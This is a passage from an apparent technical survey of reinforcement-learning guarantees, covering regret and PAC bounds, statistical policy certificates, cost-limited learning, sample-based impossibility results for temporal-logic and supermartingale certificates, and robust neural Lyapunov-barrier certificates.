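A designer can penalize failures more heavily. If the penalty for a failure is 1,000 units, a gap of 0.01 permits at most one failure in 100,000 runs. But the number of episodes in a PAC bound grows with the square of the ratio of the reward range to ε, so a range 1,000 times larger requires a million times as much data.

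A better approach is to count only failures. Zhang and colleagues also prove a regret bound of order √(SAH²Kc*) + SAH² for problems in which the learner minimises a cost, where c* is the expected cost of the best policy. If each failure costs 1, everything else costs 0 and the best policy never fails, then c* is zero and the regret is the expected number of failures. Ignoring logarithmic factors, the bound is then about SAH² however long the learner runs, or about 8,000 failures in the example. This is the closest that a regret bound comes to a safety guarantee, and it still permits failures because a learner that starts without knowledge has to discover which actions cause them.

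### Statistical policy certificates

Regret and PAC bounds describe the whole course of learning. A user can't tell from them whether the next episode will be good, and performance can drop suddenly when the learner explores. *Policy Certificates* (Dann, Li and colleagues, 2019) proposes that the algorithm report before each episode how good its policy is, so that a doctor, for example, can step in when the reported quality is too low.

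The announcement, a statistical policy certificate, has two parts. One is an interval that should contain the expected return of the next policy. The other is an upper bound on the policy's gap, which must be at least as large as the length of the interval. An algorithm satisfies an IPOC bound ("individual policy certificates") if, with probability at least 1 − δ, two conditions hold:

- **Validity:** in every episode, the interval contains the expected return, and the gap is no larger than its announced bound.
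- **Improvement:** either the sum of the announced bounds over the first K episodes stays below a stated function of K, or, for every ε, the number of episodes with an announced bound above ε stays below a stated function of ε.

Validity alone would be trivial, because an algorithm could announce the interval from 0 to H every time. The improvement condition rules this out.

The intervals must be valid for all episodes *together*. If each were valid with probability 99 percent on its own, about 10,000 in a million could be wrong, and a user who waited for an unusually good interval might pick one of the wrong ones. Under an IPOC bound, the user can stop at any episode whose announced bound looks good enough, and that bound is still valid.

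Each gap is at most its announced bound, so the regret is at most the sum of the announced bounds. Similarly, a limit on the number of announced bounds above ε, for every ε, also limits the number of gaps above ε, which gives a Uniform-PAC guarantee. It also gives an output-style guarantee, because if at most F announced bounds can exceed ε, at least one of the first F + 1 is at most ε, and the user can see which one.

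### How the algorithm computes its intervals

Dann and colleagues build on optimism, which already provides the upper end of the interval. Their algorithm, ORLC, computes upper estimates of the optimal values as described above and chooses the policy that maximises them. It then repeats the backward calculation for this policy but subtracts an allowance for uncertainty at each step, which gives lower estimates of the policy's true values. The two estimates at the starting state are the ends of the interval. The optimal return lies below the upper end and the policy's own return lies above the lower end, so the gap between them is at most the length of the interval.

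The lower estimate is harder to justify. Standard statistical inequalities apply to quantities that are fixed before the data arrive. The optimal values are fixed, but the policy's values are not, because the algorithm computes the policy from the same data it uses to evaluate it. Algorithms commonly handle this by bounding the error for every possible value function at once, which widens the interval by a factor of about √S. ORLC instead bounds the error for the optimal values and then accounts for the difference between these and the policy's values. That difference is at most the distance between ORLC's upper and lower estimates.

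This distance also improves exploration. Optimistic algorithms need a bonus for the error in their own upper estimates, which they cannot observe. Earlier proofs bounded this error indirectly, while ORLC can compute a bound from its two estimates. With stationary transitions, it announces a bound above ε in at most about

SAH²/ε² + S²AH³/ε

episodes, apart from logarithms. The first term matches the lower bound and dominates once ε is below about 1/(SH). The corresponding regret is about √(SAH²K) + S²AH³. UBEV, the previous best algorithm by this measure, had H⁴ in the first term of its PAC bound, although it also allows stage-dependent transitions, which may account for one of the two extra factors.

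The intervals take a long time to become informative. In the simplified version of ORLC, one part of the allowance is 45SH² times a factor that shrinks roughly as 1/n. For 20 states, 4 actions, 10 steps and δ = 0.05, this part alone exceeds the maximum return of 10 until the learner has tried the action about 82,000 times. The experiments on problems of this kind used a refined version, which has the same theoretical rate but tighter allowances.

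### What the experiments showed

On randomly generated problems with 20 states and 4 actions, ORLC learned faster than UBEV and UCBVI-BF, the variant of UCBVI with variance-based bonuses. Its advantage was larger with 50-step episodes than with 10-step episodes. Each published curve shows a single run, which Dann and colleagues describe as representative.

They also built a version for problems in which each episode comes with background information, such as a patient's history, that affects the rewards and transitions linearly. They tested it on a simulated problem with 10 states, 40 actions and 5 steps. When they changed the mix of backgrounds after 2 million of the 4 million episodes, the true gap and the announced bound both jumped. The correlation between the two was 0.94, although the algorithm never observes the true gap.

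A warning is less precise than this correlation suggests. In another test, with one decision per episode and a correlation of 0.88, Dann and colleagues considered a user who intervenes whenever the bound exceeds 0.2. The policy was more than 0.2 below optimal in somewhat more than 42 percent of those cases, so more than half of the interventions may have been unnecessary. Such false alarms arise because the bound must hold even in the worst case. The version with background information also satisfies only the weaker improvement condition, on the sum of the bounds, and Dann and colleagues prove that on some problems it outputs large bounds infinitely often.

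The survey *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* recommends deploying the policy only when the announced bound falls below a chosen tolerance, and collecting more data until then. It presents this as a practical tool, but with allowances as wide as those above, the bound could take a very long time to fall that low.

### How they differ from barrier certificates

A statistical policy certificate concerns the average return over runs, while a barrier certificate covers every run. A policy has an expected return of 0.95 if it earns 0 in the 5 percent of runs where it falls and 1 in the rest, or if it never falls but always loses 0.05 through delay. The statistical certificate's interval for expected return is the same for both policies, but a barrier certificate against falling can exist only for the second.

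The evidence also differs. A verifier works from a model of the dynamics, and anyone with the same model can repeat the check. The interval is computed from data, and inspecting it cannot reveal whether the samples were misleading. Dann and colleagues emphasise that the interval covers only the *expected* return, and they suggest measures that account for bad outcomes as future work.

The two come closer if the reward encodes the specification. Let an episode earn 1 if the run reaches the target within H steps without first entering the unsafe set, and 0 otherwise. The expected return is then the probability of success, and the lower end of the interval is a certified run-time probability ρ, with data confidence 1 − δ. A lower end of 0.99 means what it would mean for a RASM, provided that the samples were representative and the task ends after H steps. (For temporal-logic tasks over infinite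 runs, samples alone are not enough, as Akshay and colleagues' impossibility result indicates.)

### Learning within a cost limit

In a constrained MDP, the learner must also keep the expected cost of its policies within a limit d, so regret alone is not enough to evaluate it. One measure of constraint violation sums the expected cost minus d over all episodes, which lets episodes below the limit offset those above it. A stricter measure sums only the positive differences.

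The warehouse robot shows how violations cancel. As before, a fall costs 1, the limit is 0.02 and the aim is to finish in as few steps as possible. The Lagrangian method minimises the number of steps plus λ times the probability of a fall. This comes to 1 + 0.05λ for the shortcut and 19/9 for the detour, so the shortcut is better when λ is below about 22.2 and the detour above that. After each episode, λ changes in proportion to the chosen route's excess over the limit, which is 0.03 for the shortcut and −0.02 for the detour. λ therefore rises after a shortcut and falls after a detour, and the learner keeps switching between them, with two shortcuts for every three detours in the long run.

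The excesses then add up to about zero, so a theorem about their sum would show almost no violation. But the positive excesses alone add up to 12,000 over a million episodes, because 400,000 episodes exceed the limit by 0.03 each. The total number of falls is about 20,000, which is what the limit allows, so an insurer who pays for each fall has no reason to object. But if every episode were a different patient, 40 percent of patients would face two and a half times the permitted risk.

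Confidence intervals can prevent the cancellation. If the learner chooses only policies whose *lower* bound on expected cost is within the limit, no chosen policy's expected cost can exceed the limit by more than the width of its interval. The widths add up to order √K, by the same argument as for regret, so even the sum of positive excesses grows more slowly than K. The learner still violates the limit early on, when the intervals are wide.

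To avoid violations altogether, the learner can require the *upper* bound to be within the limit. Then, with probability at least 1 − δ, no episode exceeds the limit. The learner needs a policy that it knows is safe, because at first the upper bounds rule out almost every other policy. For example, suppose the robot knows the detour is safe but knows nothing about the shortcut. In the worst case, the shortcut always causes a fall, so the robot may take it with probability at most 0.02. At that rate, it needs about 50,000 episodes to try the shortcut 1,000 times. If 50 of those attempts end in falls, Hoeffding's inequality shows with 99.9 percent confidence that the fall probability is below 0.109. The robot may then take the shortcut with probability 0.02/0.109, or about 0.18. As the robot collects more data, this probability approaches the best allowed value of 0.4.

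"Zero violation" in this sense means that every policy stays within the limit on expected cost. The robot in the example has still fallen 50 times. If the limit were zero, the robot could never try the shortcut, because no finite number of successes proves that an action never fails. Training without any failures requires knowledge that does not come from the learner's own trials, such as the knowledge built into the safety filter of Oh and colleagues (2025).

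### Comparing the guarantees

The table lists what each kind of guarantee covers. The PAC column describes the output-style version, and the cost-limit column refers to the sum of positive excesses.

| | Regret | PAC | Statistical policy certificate | Cost-limit violation | Barrier certificate | RASM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quantity bounded | total loss of expected return | gap of the returned policy | return and gap of the next policy | total excess of expected cost | none: excludes unsafe states | probability of reach-avoid |
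| Runs covered | average over runs | average over runs | average over runs | average over runs | every run | a fraction of at least ρ |
| Source of probability | training data | training data | training data | training data | none | noise at run time |
| Knowledge of the dynamics | finite states and actions | finite states and actions | finite states and actions | the same; a safe policy for zero violation | full model | full model, including noise |
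| Limit on data needed | yes | yes | yes | yes | no | no |
| Optimality | on average, in the long run | within ε | within the announced bound | best policy within the limit, if regret is also bounded | no | no |
| When the method falls short | no warning | no warning | a wide interval is a warning, a false one is not | no warning | verifier rejects or returns "unknown" | verifier rejects or returns "unknown" |

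The strongest argument for regret and PAC bounds is that they measure how well an algorithm learns, which a certificate does not. A robot that never leaves its starting point can have a valid barrier certificate. The correctness theorem for the train-and-check loop holds no matter how long the loop runs or how slowly the resulting policy works. Regret and PAC bounds need no model, cover the learning period, and show how much data is enough.

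Certificates exclude a specific event, and high reward elsewhere cannot offset it. They can cover continuous states and runs of unlimited length. A reward bound can express safety only if the designer encodes safety in the reward or the cost, and even then it limits how often failures happen without excluding them.

Regret and PAC guarantees can also be combined with certificates. If the states and actions are finite, the bounds in this section apply to the filtered environment of Oh and colleagues. A learner with a PAC guarantee would then stay safe throughout training and, after a known number of episodes, return a policy within ε of the best one that the filter allows. The safety guarantee holds for every run if the model is correct, while the efficiency guarantee holds with probability 1 − δ and requires only data.

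## Can a correct policy or certificate be learned from samples alone?

An engineer who has a simulator or a robot, but no model, would like to know how many samples are needed to learn a policy or a certificate for runs of any length. Such a result would combine the strengths of PAC bounds and certificates. Researchers know fairly precisely when this is possible for finite MDPs. Samples alone are not enough, but samples combined with a modest amount of extra knowledge about the MDP can be.

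### How one rare transition defeats the learner

Yang, Littman and Carbin (2021), in *On the (In)Tractability of Reinforcement Learning for LTL Objectives*, study tasks written in linear temporal logic (LTL). They require an output-style PAC guarantee on the probability of satisfying the formula instead of on the expected return. The number of samples may depend on ε, δ, the formula and the numbers of states and actions, but not on the transition probabilities, because the learner does not know them. They prove that such a learner exists exactly when some fixed number of steps is always enough to decide whether the formula is satisfied. "Stay off the stairs for 100 steps" meets this condition, but "never enter the stairwell" and "eventually reach the charger" do not, because a later step could still break the first or satisfy the second.

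The proof uses two MDPs that look the same for a long time. Suppose a robot stands in a lobby with two doors. Each time it tries a door, the door opens with probability p and the robot goes through for good. Otherwise the door sticks and the robot stays in the lobby. In one MDP the left door leads to the charger and the right door to the stairwell, and in the other the destinations are swapped. Always trying the correct door reaches the charger with probability 1, however small p is.

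Until a door opens, both models produce the same data. A policy that reaches the charger with probability x in one model reaches it with probability 1 − x in the other, so no policy is close to optimal in both. A learner that has not seen a door open will therefore fail at least half the time in one of the two models. All N attempts fail with probability (1 − p)^N, so the learner's total probability of failure in that model is at least (1 − p)^N/2. Keeping this below δ requires

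N ≥ ln(2δ) / ln(1 − p).

For δ = 0.05, this is 2.3 million attempts when p is one in a million and 2.3 billion when p is one in a billion. No number of samples that the learner fixes in advance is enough for every value of p.

The argument extends to every formula that cannot be decided within a fixed number of steps. Yang and colleagues show that each of these formulas has a pattern of events that can repeat any number of times and still be followed by events that change whether the formula is satisfied. For "never enter the stairwell", the pattern is staying in safe places. Repeating it forever satisfies the formula, but entering the stairwell at any point violates it. For "eventually reach the charger", the pattern is staying away from the charger. Repeating it forever violates the formula, but a single arrival satisfies it. In the proof, the pattern occurs in the lobby and behind one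 door, and the events that change the result occur behind the other. The choice of door then determines whether the run satisfies the formula, so the same bound applies.

A deadline removes this difficulty, because a transition too rare to appear in the data has little effect on the probability of success within the deadline. If p is one in a billion, the choice of door changes the probability of reaching the charger within 100 steps by at most one in ten million. Yang and colleagues convert a formula with a deadline into a reward over a fixed number of steps and apply an existing PAC algorithm. This is the natural solution in many applications, since a robot that needs a billion attempts to open a door has no practical use. But the designer has to choose the deadline, and longer deadlines require more samples.

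They also tested published learning algorithms on the task of eventually reaching a goal in the two-action model, with p between 0.1 and 0.001. The number of samples needed to find a near-optimal policy in 90 percent of trials rose steeply as p fell.

### Why the best policy can change abruptly

Also in 2021, Alur, Bansal and colleagues separately proved in *A Framework for Transforming Specifications in Reinforcement Learning* that no PAC algorithm exists for safety specifications under the mistake-style definition of PAC. Their proof also compares two models that differ in which of two options carries a tiny risk at each step.

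They trace the problem to a lack of robustness. If an action is safe with probability 1 at each step, repeating it keeps the system safe forever with probability 1. If that probability is even one billionth lower, the system will eventually fail with probability 1. A tiny error in an estimated model can therefore change the probability of lasting safety from 1 to 0. Alur and colleagues describe two models that can be made arbitrarily close, yet the best policy for one has probability 0 of staying safe in the other, where a different policy stays safe with probability 1.

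By contrast, a tiny risk per step barely changes a discounted value. If each safe step earns 1 and γ = 0.99, the same risk of one in a billion per step lowers the value from 100 to about 99.99999. PAC algorithms exist for discounted rewards, but Alur and colleagues prove that no single discounted reward can replace the specification and give the right policy for every set of transition probabilities, even if the reward can depend on the whole history.

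For example, when the warehouse robot has a 10 percent chance of slipping in the corridor and γ = 0.99, the detour is worth about 0.989 and the shortcut 0.95, so the learner chooses the detour, which always reaches the charger eventually. If the chance of slipping rises to 90 percent, the detour still reaches the charger with probability 1, but its value falls to about 0.908 and the learner chooses the shortcut. A γ closer to 1 would correct this, but the designer would have to know the chance of slipping to set it. Alur and colleagues find the same limitation in published translations from temporal logic to rewards, which preserve the best policy only when γ exceeds a threshold that depends on the transition probabilities.

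*Computably Continuous Reinforcement-Learning Objectives are PAC-learnable* (Yang, Littman and Carbin, 2023) gives a general condition under which an objective can be learned. An objective assigns a score to each infinite run. It is uniformly continuous if, for every ε, there is a number of steps H such that any two runs that agree for their first H steps have scores within ε of each other. The learner can ignore everything after step H. For example, if the score is the discounted sum of rewards between 0 and 1 with γ = 0.99, the rewards after step 917 add less than 0.01. The objective of eventually reaching a goal has no such H, because a run that has not reached the goal by step H may still score either 0 or 1.

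Every uniformly continuous objective is provably PAC-learnable. If a program can also compute the objective's value to any desired accuracy, the learner needs only a bounded amount of computation. Uniform continuity is sufficient but not necessary. It covers three objectives from earlier work whose learnability was unknown, including a discounted reward built from an automaton for a temporal-logic task. This is consistent with the impossibility theorem. The learner finds a near-optimal policy for the discounted objective after a known number of samples, but whether that policy suits the original formula still depends on the unknown threshold for γ.

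### Extra knowledge that restores the guarantee

The two-door argument works only if p can be arbitrarily small, so it fails if the learner knows a minimum transition probability p_min, a positive lower bound on the probability of every possible transition. After n tries of an action, any given possible transition remains unseen with probability at most (1 − p_min)^n. For p_min = 0.1, 29 tries bring this below 5 percent. For p_min = one in a million, it takes about 3 million. Yang and colleagues cite a 2014 algorithm by Brázdil and others that uses p_min to obtain a PAC guarantee for temporal-logic tasks.

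The learner cannot get p_min from the samples, because any finite dataset is compatible with a still rarer transition. The value has to come from elsewhere, such as simulator code in which an engineer can read the smallest probabilities.

Learning can require many samples even when p_min is known. If a robot must make ten successful moves in a row, each with probability 0.1, it may take billions of steps to reach its target. Another parameter, the expected conditional distance, measures this directly as the average number of steps to the target among runs that reach it. Svoboda, Bansal and Chatterjee introduced it for MDPs in 2024.

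If a bound L on this distance is known, the learner can end every run after a fixed number of steps H, which makes the task a fixed-horizon one. Suppose an optimal policy's successful runs last at most L steps on average. By Markov's inequality, at most a fraction L/H of these runs take more than H steps, so setting H = L/ε lowers the probability of success by at most ε. For L = 50 and ε = 0.01, H is 5,000. In the lobby, the distance is 1/p, so the bound rules out values of p below 1/L.

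*PAC Learning in Turn-Based Stochastic Games with Reachability Objectives* (Asadi, Chatterjee and Kebis, 2026) extends the idea to games in which one player tries to reach the target and the other tries to prevent it. Each player runs its own learning algorithm and sees only the states where it has to move. The number of samples is polynomial in the numbers of states and actions, the bound on the distance, 1/ε and 1/δ. The players must cooperate while they learn, although they are opponents afterwards. Otherwise the defending player could end every practice game by moving straight to the target, and the other player would learn nothing useful.

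Other results assume that the learner knows which transitions are possible, or how quickly the system settles into its long-run behaviour. Another approach is to weaken the guarantee. A 2019 algorithm by Ashok and others, for tasks that require eventually reaching a goal, runs for a chosen time and returns a policy together with the ε it can guarantee. Yang and colleagues point out that this ε may be 1, in which case the guarantee is empty.

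### Convergence without a known stopping point

A learner without extra knowledge can still be certain to find an optimal policy eventually. *Reinforcement Learning for Reachability* (Palasamudram, Svoboda and colleagues, 2026) achieves this with an algorithm that guesses p_min. At stage k, the algorithm assumes that p_min is at least 1/2^k and draws enough samples for a PAC guarantee under that assumption, with ε and δ also set to 1/2^k. It then outputs a policy.

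If the true minimum is one in a million, the guess is low enough from stage 20 onwards, since 1/2^20 is just under one in a million. From then on, the policy output at stage k is within 1/2^k of optimal with probability at least 1 − 1/2^k. For these tasks, the algorithm only has to consider policies that choose one fixed action in each state. Only finitely many such policies exist, so there is a gap between the best success probability and the next best. Once 1/2^k is smaller than this gap, any policy within 1/2^k of optimal is optimal. The failure probabilities of the stages have a finite sum, so by the Borel–Cantelli lemma, with probability 1, only finitely many stages fail and every policy the algorithm outputs after some stage is optimal.

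The stage at which this happens depends on p_min and the gap, both unknown to the learner. An engineer who stops after stage 30 has a PAC guarantee only if p_min is at least about one in a billion. Palasamudram and colleagues report that optimal policies appeared quickly on standard benchmarks, but the learner's data cannot confirm that it has found one.

### Learning a certificate for a fixed policy

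Akshay and colleagues instead fix the policy and require the learner to produce an RSM, the certificate for arrival with probability 1. Their impossibility theorem, mentioned at the start, is correct, but their proof has a gap.

The example from Akshay and colleagues has three states. In its simplest form, the start always leads to a middle state, which leads to the target with a small probability p and otherwise stays where it is. If p is one in a million, a learner needs about 3 million samples for a 95 percent chance of seeing the middle state lead to the target. Until it sees this transition, its data look the same as data from a model where the middle state is a trap and no RSM exists. Akshay and colleagues infer that the learner cannot output a correct RSM before it has seen the transition.

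But the learner can guess an RSM without any samples. Let V be 2 at the start, 1 in the middle and 0 at the target. V falls by 1 from the start. From the middle, its average at the next state is 1 − p, so it falls by p on average. V is therefore a valid RSM for every positive p. The guess is wrong in the trap model, but any answer would be, because that model has no RSM. A definition that required a correct RSM even there would make learning trivially impossible.

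The theorem can be saved by comparing two models that each have RSMs but share none. Akshay and colleagues do not give this argument, which is similar to the one with the two doors. The states are a, b and the target.

- In the first model, a moves to b with probability p, and b moves to the target with probability p.
- In the second, b moves to a with probability p, and a moves to the target with probability p.

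In both models, a system in state a or b otherwise stays there. In the first model, V falls on average by p(V(a) − V(b)) from a, so an RSM must have V(a) > V(b). In the second, an RSM must have V(b) > V(a), so no function can be an RSM for both models.

The two models produce identical data until the learner sees a transition from a or b to another state, even if it can sample from any state. If it stops before then, its output is wrong at least half the time in one of the models. As with the doors, the learner needs at least ln(2δ)/ln(1 − p) samples, or 2.3 million for δ = 0.05 and p = one in a million. No fixed number of samples is enough for every p, so the impossibility theorem holds.

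Akshay and colleagues also claim that samples are not enough to determine whether a *given* V is an RSM. The comparison with the trap supports this claim, because a verifier must reject V = 2, 1, 0 if the middle state is a trap. A verifier that has seen no exit may therefore accept V with probability at most δ. If the exit exists but is rare, the verifier wrongly rejects V with probability at least (1 − δ)(1 − p)^N. For the same δ and p, keeping this probability below δ takes about 2.9 million samples.

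### Transferring a certificate to the real system

When p_min is known, Akshay and colleagues estimate the transition probabilities, compute an RSM for the estimated model and prove that it is also valid for the true one. Let P be the true probabilities, P′ the estimates, and η the sum of |P − P′| over all transitions. Suppose V is an RSM for the estimated model with decrease margin c and largest value B.

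At any state, the average of V at the next state is the sum of the transition probabilities multiplied by the values of V. If P replaces P′, this sum changes by at most Bη. The true average is therefore at most

V(x) − c + Bη.

If η is smaller than c/B, V still falls by at least c − Bη on average, so it is an RSM for the real system.

This threshold can be doubled without further assumptions. The probabilities out of a state add up to 1 in both models, so the total increase from one model to the other equals the total decrease. At most η/2 of probability can therefore move from low values of V to high ones. This raises the average by at most Bη/2, so an error below 2c/B is small enough. Akshay and colleagues use the stricter threshold, c/B.

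The transfer theorem does not need p_min, and standard statistical inequalities bound η from the number of samples alone. A learner can therefore estimate the model, compute V, c and B, and test whether the bound on η is below c/B. If so, V is a valid certificate with confidence 1 − δ. If not, the learner collects more data and tries again, using bounds that hold for all rounds together. This does not contradict the impossibility theorem, because without p_min nobody can say in advance how long the learner will take.

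### The price of a limit on the number of samples

To limit the number of samples in advance, Akshay and colleagues use the expected hitting time as the RSM, for which c = 1. They need a bound on its largest value, B. Let D be the most steps any state needs to reach the target along a shortest path. In the true model, each step of such a path has probability at least p_min, so the system reaches the target within D steps with probability at least p_min^D. If it doesn't, the same bound applies to the next D steps. The average number of these D-step attempts is at most 1/p_min^D, so the expected hitting time is at most D/p_min^D.

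The estimated probabilities can be somewhat lower than the true ones. If η is at most p_min/2, every step of the path still has probability at least p_min/2 in the estimated model, so B is at most D/(p_min/2)^D. The learning theorem requires a model error of at most

(p_min/2)^D / (2D).

For p_min = 0.1 and D = 10, this is about 5 × 10⁻¹⁵. The number of samples needed to estimate a probability grows with the inverse square of the allowed error, so ordinary estimation would take roughly 10²⁸ samples. The learner doesn't know D either, and may have to assume it is one less than the number of states.

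Akshay and colleagues leave open whether the number of samples must grow exponentially with D. The answer depends on where the learner can take its samples. Their paper describes one setting in which the learner can query any state and another in which it can only take steps and reset the system to its initial state.

If the learner can query any state, the exponential cost is avoidable. In a finite MDP, arrival with probability 1 depends only on which transitions are possible. The learner can sample each state until it has seen a path of transitions from every state to the target. Let d be the length of the shortest observed path from a state, and redefine D as the largest such d. Every observed transition exists, so its probability is at least p_min. From distance d, the system therefore moves to distance d − 1 with probability at least p_min, and otherwise it is at worst at distance D.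 Let V be 0 at the target and let it rise by

1 / p_min^(D − d + 1)

from distance d − 1 to distance d. This V falls by at least 1 on average at every state outside the target.

For p_min = 0.1 and D = 2, the values at distances 0, 1 and 2 are 0, 100 and 110. From distance 2, the average value at the next state is at most 0.1 × 100 + 0.9 × 110 = 109. From distance 1, it is at most 0.9 × 110 = 99.

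With ten states outside the target and p_min = 0.1, 51 samples from each state are enough to observe all the necessary transitions with 95 percent confidence. The total is 510 samples, compared with about 10²⁸ for the hitting time. The values of V still grow exponentially with D, but the learner computes them from a formula instead of estimating them. If p_min is correct, the certificate is certain to be valid, because the learner uses only transitions it has seen. The remaining 5 percent is the chance that it needs more samples.

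If the learner can only start from the initial state, it can need exponentially many steps. Suppose the system has to make ten successful moves in a row, each with probability 0.1, and any failure sends it back to the start. Getting through takes about 11 billion steps on average. If the states a and b from the earlier example lie beyond this point, the learner cannot find out which should have the higher value until it gets there.

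### Seven benchmarks

Akshay and colleagues tested the transfer condition on seven finite MDPs. The fourth column of the table gives 1 − Bη, the margin their theorem guarantees. The last column gives the smallest average decrease in V in the "true" model. This decrease must be positive for V to be valid.

| Benchmark | Largest value B | Error η | Guaranteed margin | Actual margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
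| Sparse model with 100 states | 10,667 | 0.01 | −105.67 | 0.958 |
| Cycle, forward probabilities 0.01 | 200 | 0.0167 | −2.33 | 0.500 |
| Cycle with one 0.01 bottleneck | 82.5 | 0.02 | −0.65 | 0.783 |
| Cycle, forward probabilities 0.1 | 20 | 0.02 | 0.60 | 0.933 |
| Chain with backward drift | 15.7 | 0.01 | 0.84 | 0.997 |
| Gridworld | 5.0 | 0.01 | 0.95 | 0.998 |
| Model without cycles | 3.1 | 0.01 | 0.97 | 0.999 |

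The certificate was valid in all seven cases, including three for which the theorem gives no guarantee. B is large in those three because rare transitions make the hitting time very long. Akshay and colleagues conclude that their condition is conservative. With the doubled threshold, the guaranteed margin for the bottleneck model would be 1 − 82.5 × 0.02/2, or 0.175, so that certificate would pass, but the other two would still fail.

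In their experiments, Akshay and colleagues computed V on one model and then changed its probabilities slightly to create the "true" model, so nothing was learned from samples. The results show that each certificate survived one particular change, but other changes of the same size can be more harmful. In the cycle with forward probabilities of 0.01, the three states outside the target have the values 150, 200 and 150. At a state with value 150, V falls by exactly 1 on average in the original model. If 0.006 of that state's probability moves from the target to the state with value 200, the average of V at the next state rises by 1.2, and V is no longer an RSM. The total error is then 0.012, less than the 0.0167 in the experiment. For this model, the original condition allows errors below 0.005 and the doubled one allows errors below 0.01, so the doubled threshold is close to the true limit.

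The 100-state model may leave more room for improvement. Akshay and colleagues note that a single rare transition can make B very large without affecting how much V decreases elsewhere. An error that moves probability between two states with similar values of V matters little, even if both values are in the thousands. A sharper test would multiply each possible error by the difference in V it can cause, but that requires knowing which transitions are possible.

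## How can a certificate hold when a continuous system's dynamics are uncertain?

For a finite MDP, a learner can bound the error in every transition probability and test whether a certificate holds despite that error. A robot with continuous positions and speeds has infinitely many possible transitions, so no dataset covers them all. To certify the real robot, an engineer has to assume something about how it behaves between the observed states.

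Supermartingale certificates account for randomness in the system, but not for a lack of knowledge about it. When the dynamics are uncertain, an engineer can look for a certificate that holds for every model in a stated set, use data to learn a set that probably contains the true model, or test a certificate on sampled runs without any model.

### A margin for errors in the next state

Suppose a model predicts the next state f(x), but the true next state y may lie anywhere within a distance r of it. If the certificate V has Lipschitz constant L, then V(y) is at most V(f(x)) + Lr. It follows that if

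V(f(x)) ≤ V(x) − c − Lr,

then V(y) ≤ V(x) − c. In other words, V falls by at least c in the real system if it falls by at least c + Lr in the model. The rest of the deterministic reach-avoid proof stays the same, even if the error changes from step to step. No probability appears in this guarantee. It covers every run, as long as the error never exceeds r.

In an earlier example, the engineer's model was x′ = 1.2x + u, but the true coefficient was 1.3. For states with |x| up to 2, the model's error is at most 0.2. With the policy u = −0.7x, the function V = |x| has L = 1 and falls by more than 0.25 in the model everywhere outside the target |x| ≤ 0.5, so it remains a valid certificate for any error below 0.25, including this one. The function V = x² has the same level sets, but its slope reaches 4 and its fall can be as small as 0.1875, so the margin test allows only errors below about 0.047.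 A direct calculation shows that x² also remains valid for errors up to 0.25. The test is too cautious because it combines the steepest slope with the smallest fall, which occur at different states.

*Formal Synthesis of Certifiably Robust Neural Lyapunov-Barrier Certificates* (Wang, Wu and Singh, 2026) applies the margin condition to neural reach-avoid certificates. It uses a train-and-check loop and compares three ways of training for robustness. The first searches near the predicted next state for the point where V is largest and trains V to fall even if the system lands there. The second adds an allowance for the error to the loss, and the third limits the Lipschitz constant of the certificate network. The verifier Marabou then finds the largest error r for which V still falls at every relevant state.

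The table shows this certified error for an inverted pendulum and for two-dimensional spacecraft docking. It also shows how often simulated runs succeeded when an adversary chose the error at each step to make V as large as possible.

| Training method | Pendulum: certified error | Pendulum: success at error 0.01 | Docking: certified error | Docking: success at error 0.03 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.0015 | 39% | 0.0094 | 41% |
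| Search for the worst point | 0.0078 | 89% | 0.0131 | 51% |
| Allowance in the loss | 0.0033 | 69% | 0.0156 | 100% |
| Limited Lipschitz constant | 0.0084 | 70% | 0.0172 | 100% |

Limiting the Lipschitz constant gave the largest certified errors. On the pendulum, the certified error was 5.6 times that of ordinary training (the paper reports the increase, 4.6 times). The search for the worst point did less well when the errors were larger than those used in training. On the docking task with an error of 0.05, it succeeded in 17 percent of runs, compared with 34 percent for ordinary training.

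When the errors were random instead of adversarial, all the policies succeeded in every run, even with errors of up to 0.05. Random errors tend to cancel out over many steps, but a wrong mass or a steady wind causes errors in a consistent direction. Tests with random noise may therefore greatly overstate how well a policy tolerates a faulty model.

Wang and colleagues fix V at −10 in the goal and 1.2 in the unsafe set. V therefore jumps at the edges of these sets, and the network's Lipschitz constant does not limit those jumps. The certified errors in the table do not depend on that constant, because Marabou checked the robust condition directly.

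Robust neural certificates go back at least to *Safe Nonlinear Control Using Robust Neural Lyapunov-Barrier Functions* (2021), but Wang and colleagues describe theirs as the first that provably satisfy the robust decrease condition. A constant bound r on the disturbance rules out convergence to an exact point, because the disturbance can keep pushing the system away from it. *Learning Robust Control Lyapunov Functions through Lipschitz Neural Networks* (Wei, Krishnamurthy and Khorrami, 2026) instead uses a bound that depends on the state. If such a bound shrinks to zero at the goal, convergence is possible again.

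*Learning Neural Network Controllers with Certified Robust Performance via Adversarial Training* (Junnarkar, Sonmez and Arcak, 2026) certifies dissipativity, which limits how much "energy" a disturbance can add to the system. Its certified regions are up to 78 times larger than those of a more traditional method that the paper derives for comparison.

Robust guarantees are also possible for systems with more than 50 state variables. *Certified Robust Invariant Polytope Training in Neural Controlled ODEs* (Harapanahalli and Coogan, 2026) trains controllers together with a flat-sided region that no disturbance in the stated set can push the system out of. To prove that the region is invariant, the method constructs a larger system and checks the signs at a single point.

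### Unknown constants

When a model has the wrong mass, a bound on its next-state error also allows the mass to change at every step. As a result, there may be no valid certificate even when the policy works for every possible constant mass.

Suppose the state is a pair (x, y), and the next state is (2y, 0) in model A and (0, 2x) in model B. In either model alone, every run reaches (0, 0) within two steps. But if the system can switch between the models, a run can go from (1, 0) to (0, 2) under B, then to (4, 0) under A, and continue to grow, so no single function can certify convergence under arbitrary switching. If the model is unknown but fixed, the certificate can depend on the model. For example, |x| + 3|y| decreases under model A, and 3|x| + |y| decreases under model B.

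*Supermartingale Certificates for Parametric MDPs* (Mallik and Žikelić, 2026) handles random systems with unknown constants by adding the constants u to the state and requiring that they never change. The certificate V(s, u) must then meet the usual supermartingale conditions for every state s and every u in a given region. If it does, the specification holds with probability at least ρ for each u in the region, so the engineer doesn't have to say how likely the different values of u are.

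The policy may also depend on u. A certificate can therefore prove that a suitable policy exists for every mass, but an engineer who does not know the mass cannot tell which policy to use. For deployment, the engineer needs either one policy that works throughout the region or a way to measure u.

Their main example is a walk on the real line,

s′ = s + a + m + kW,

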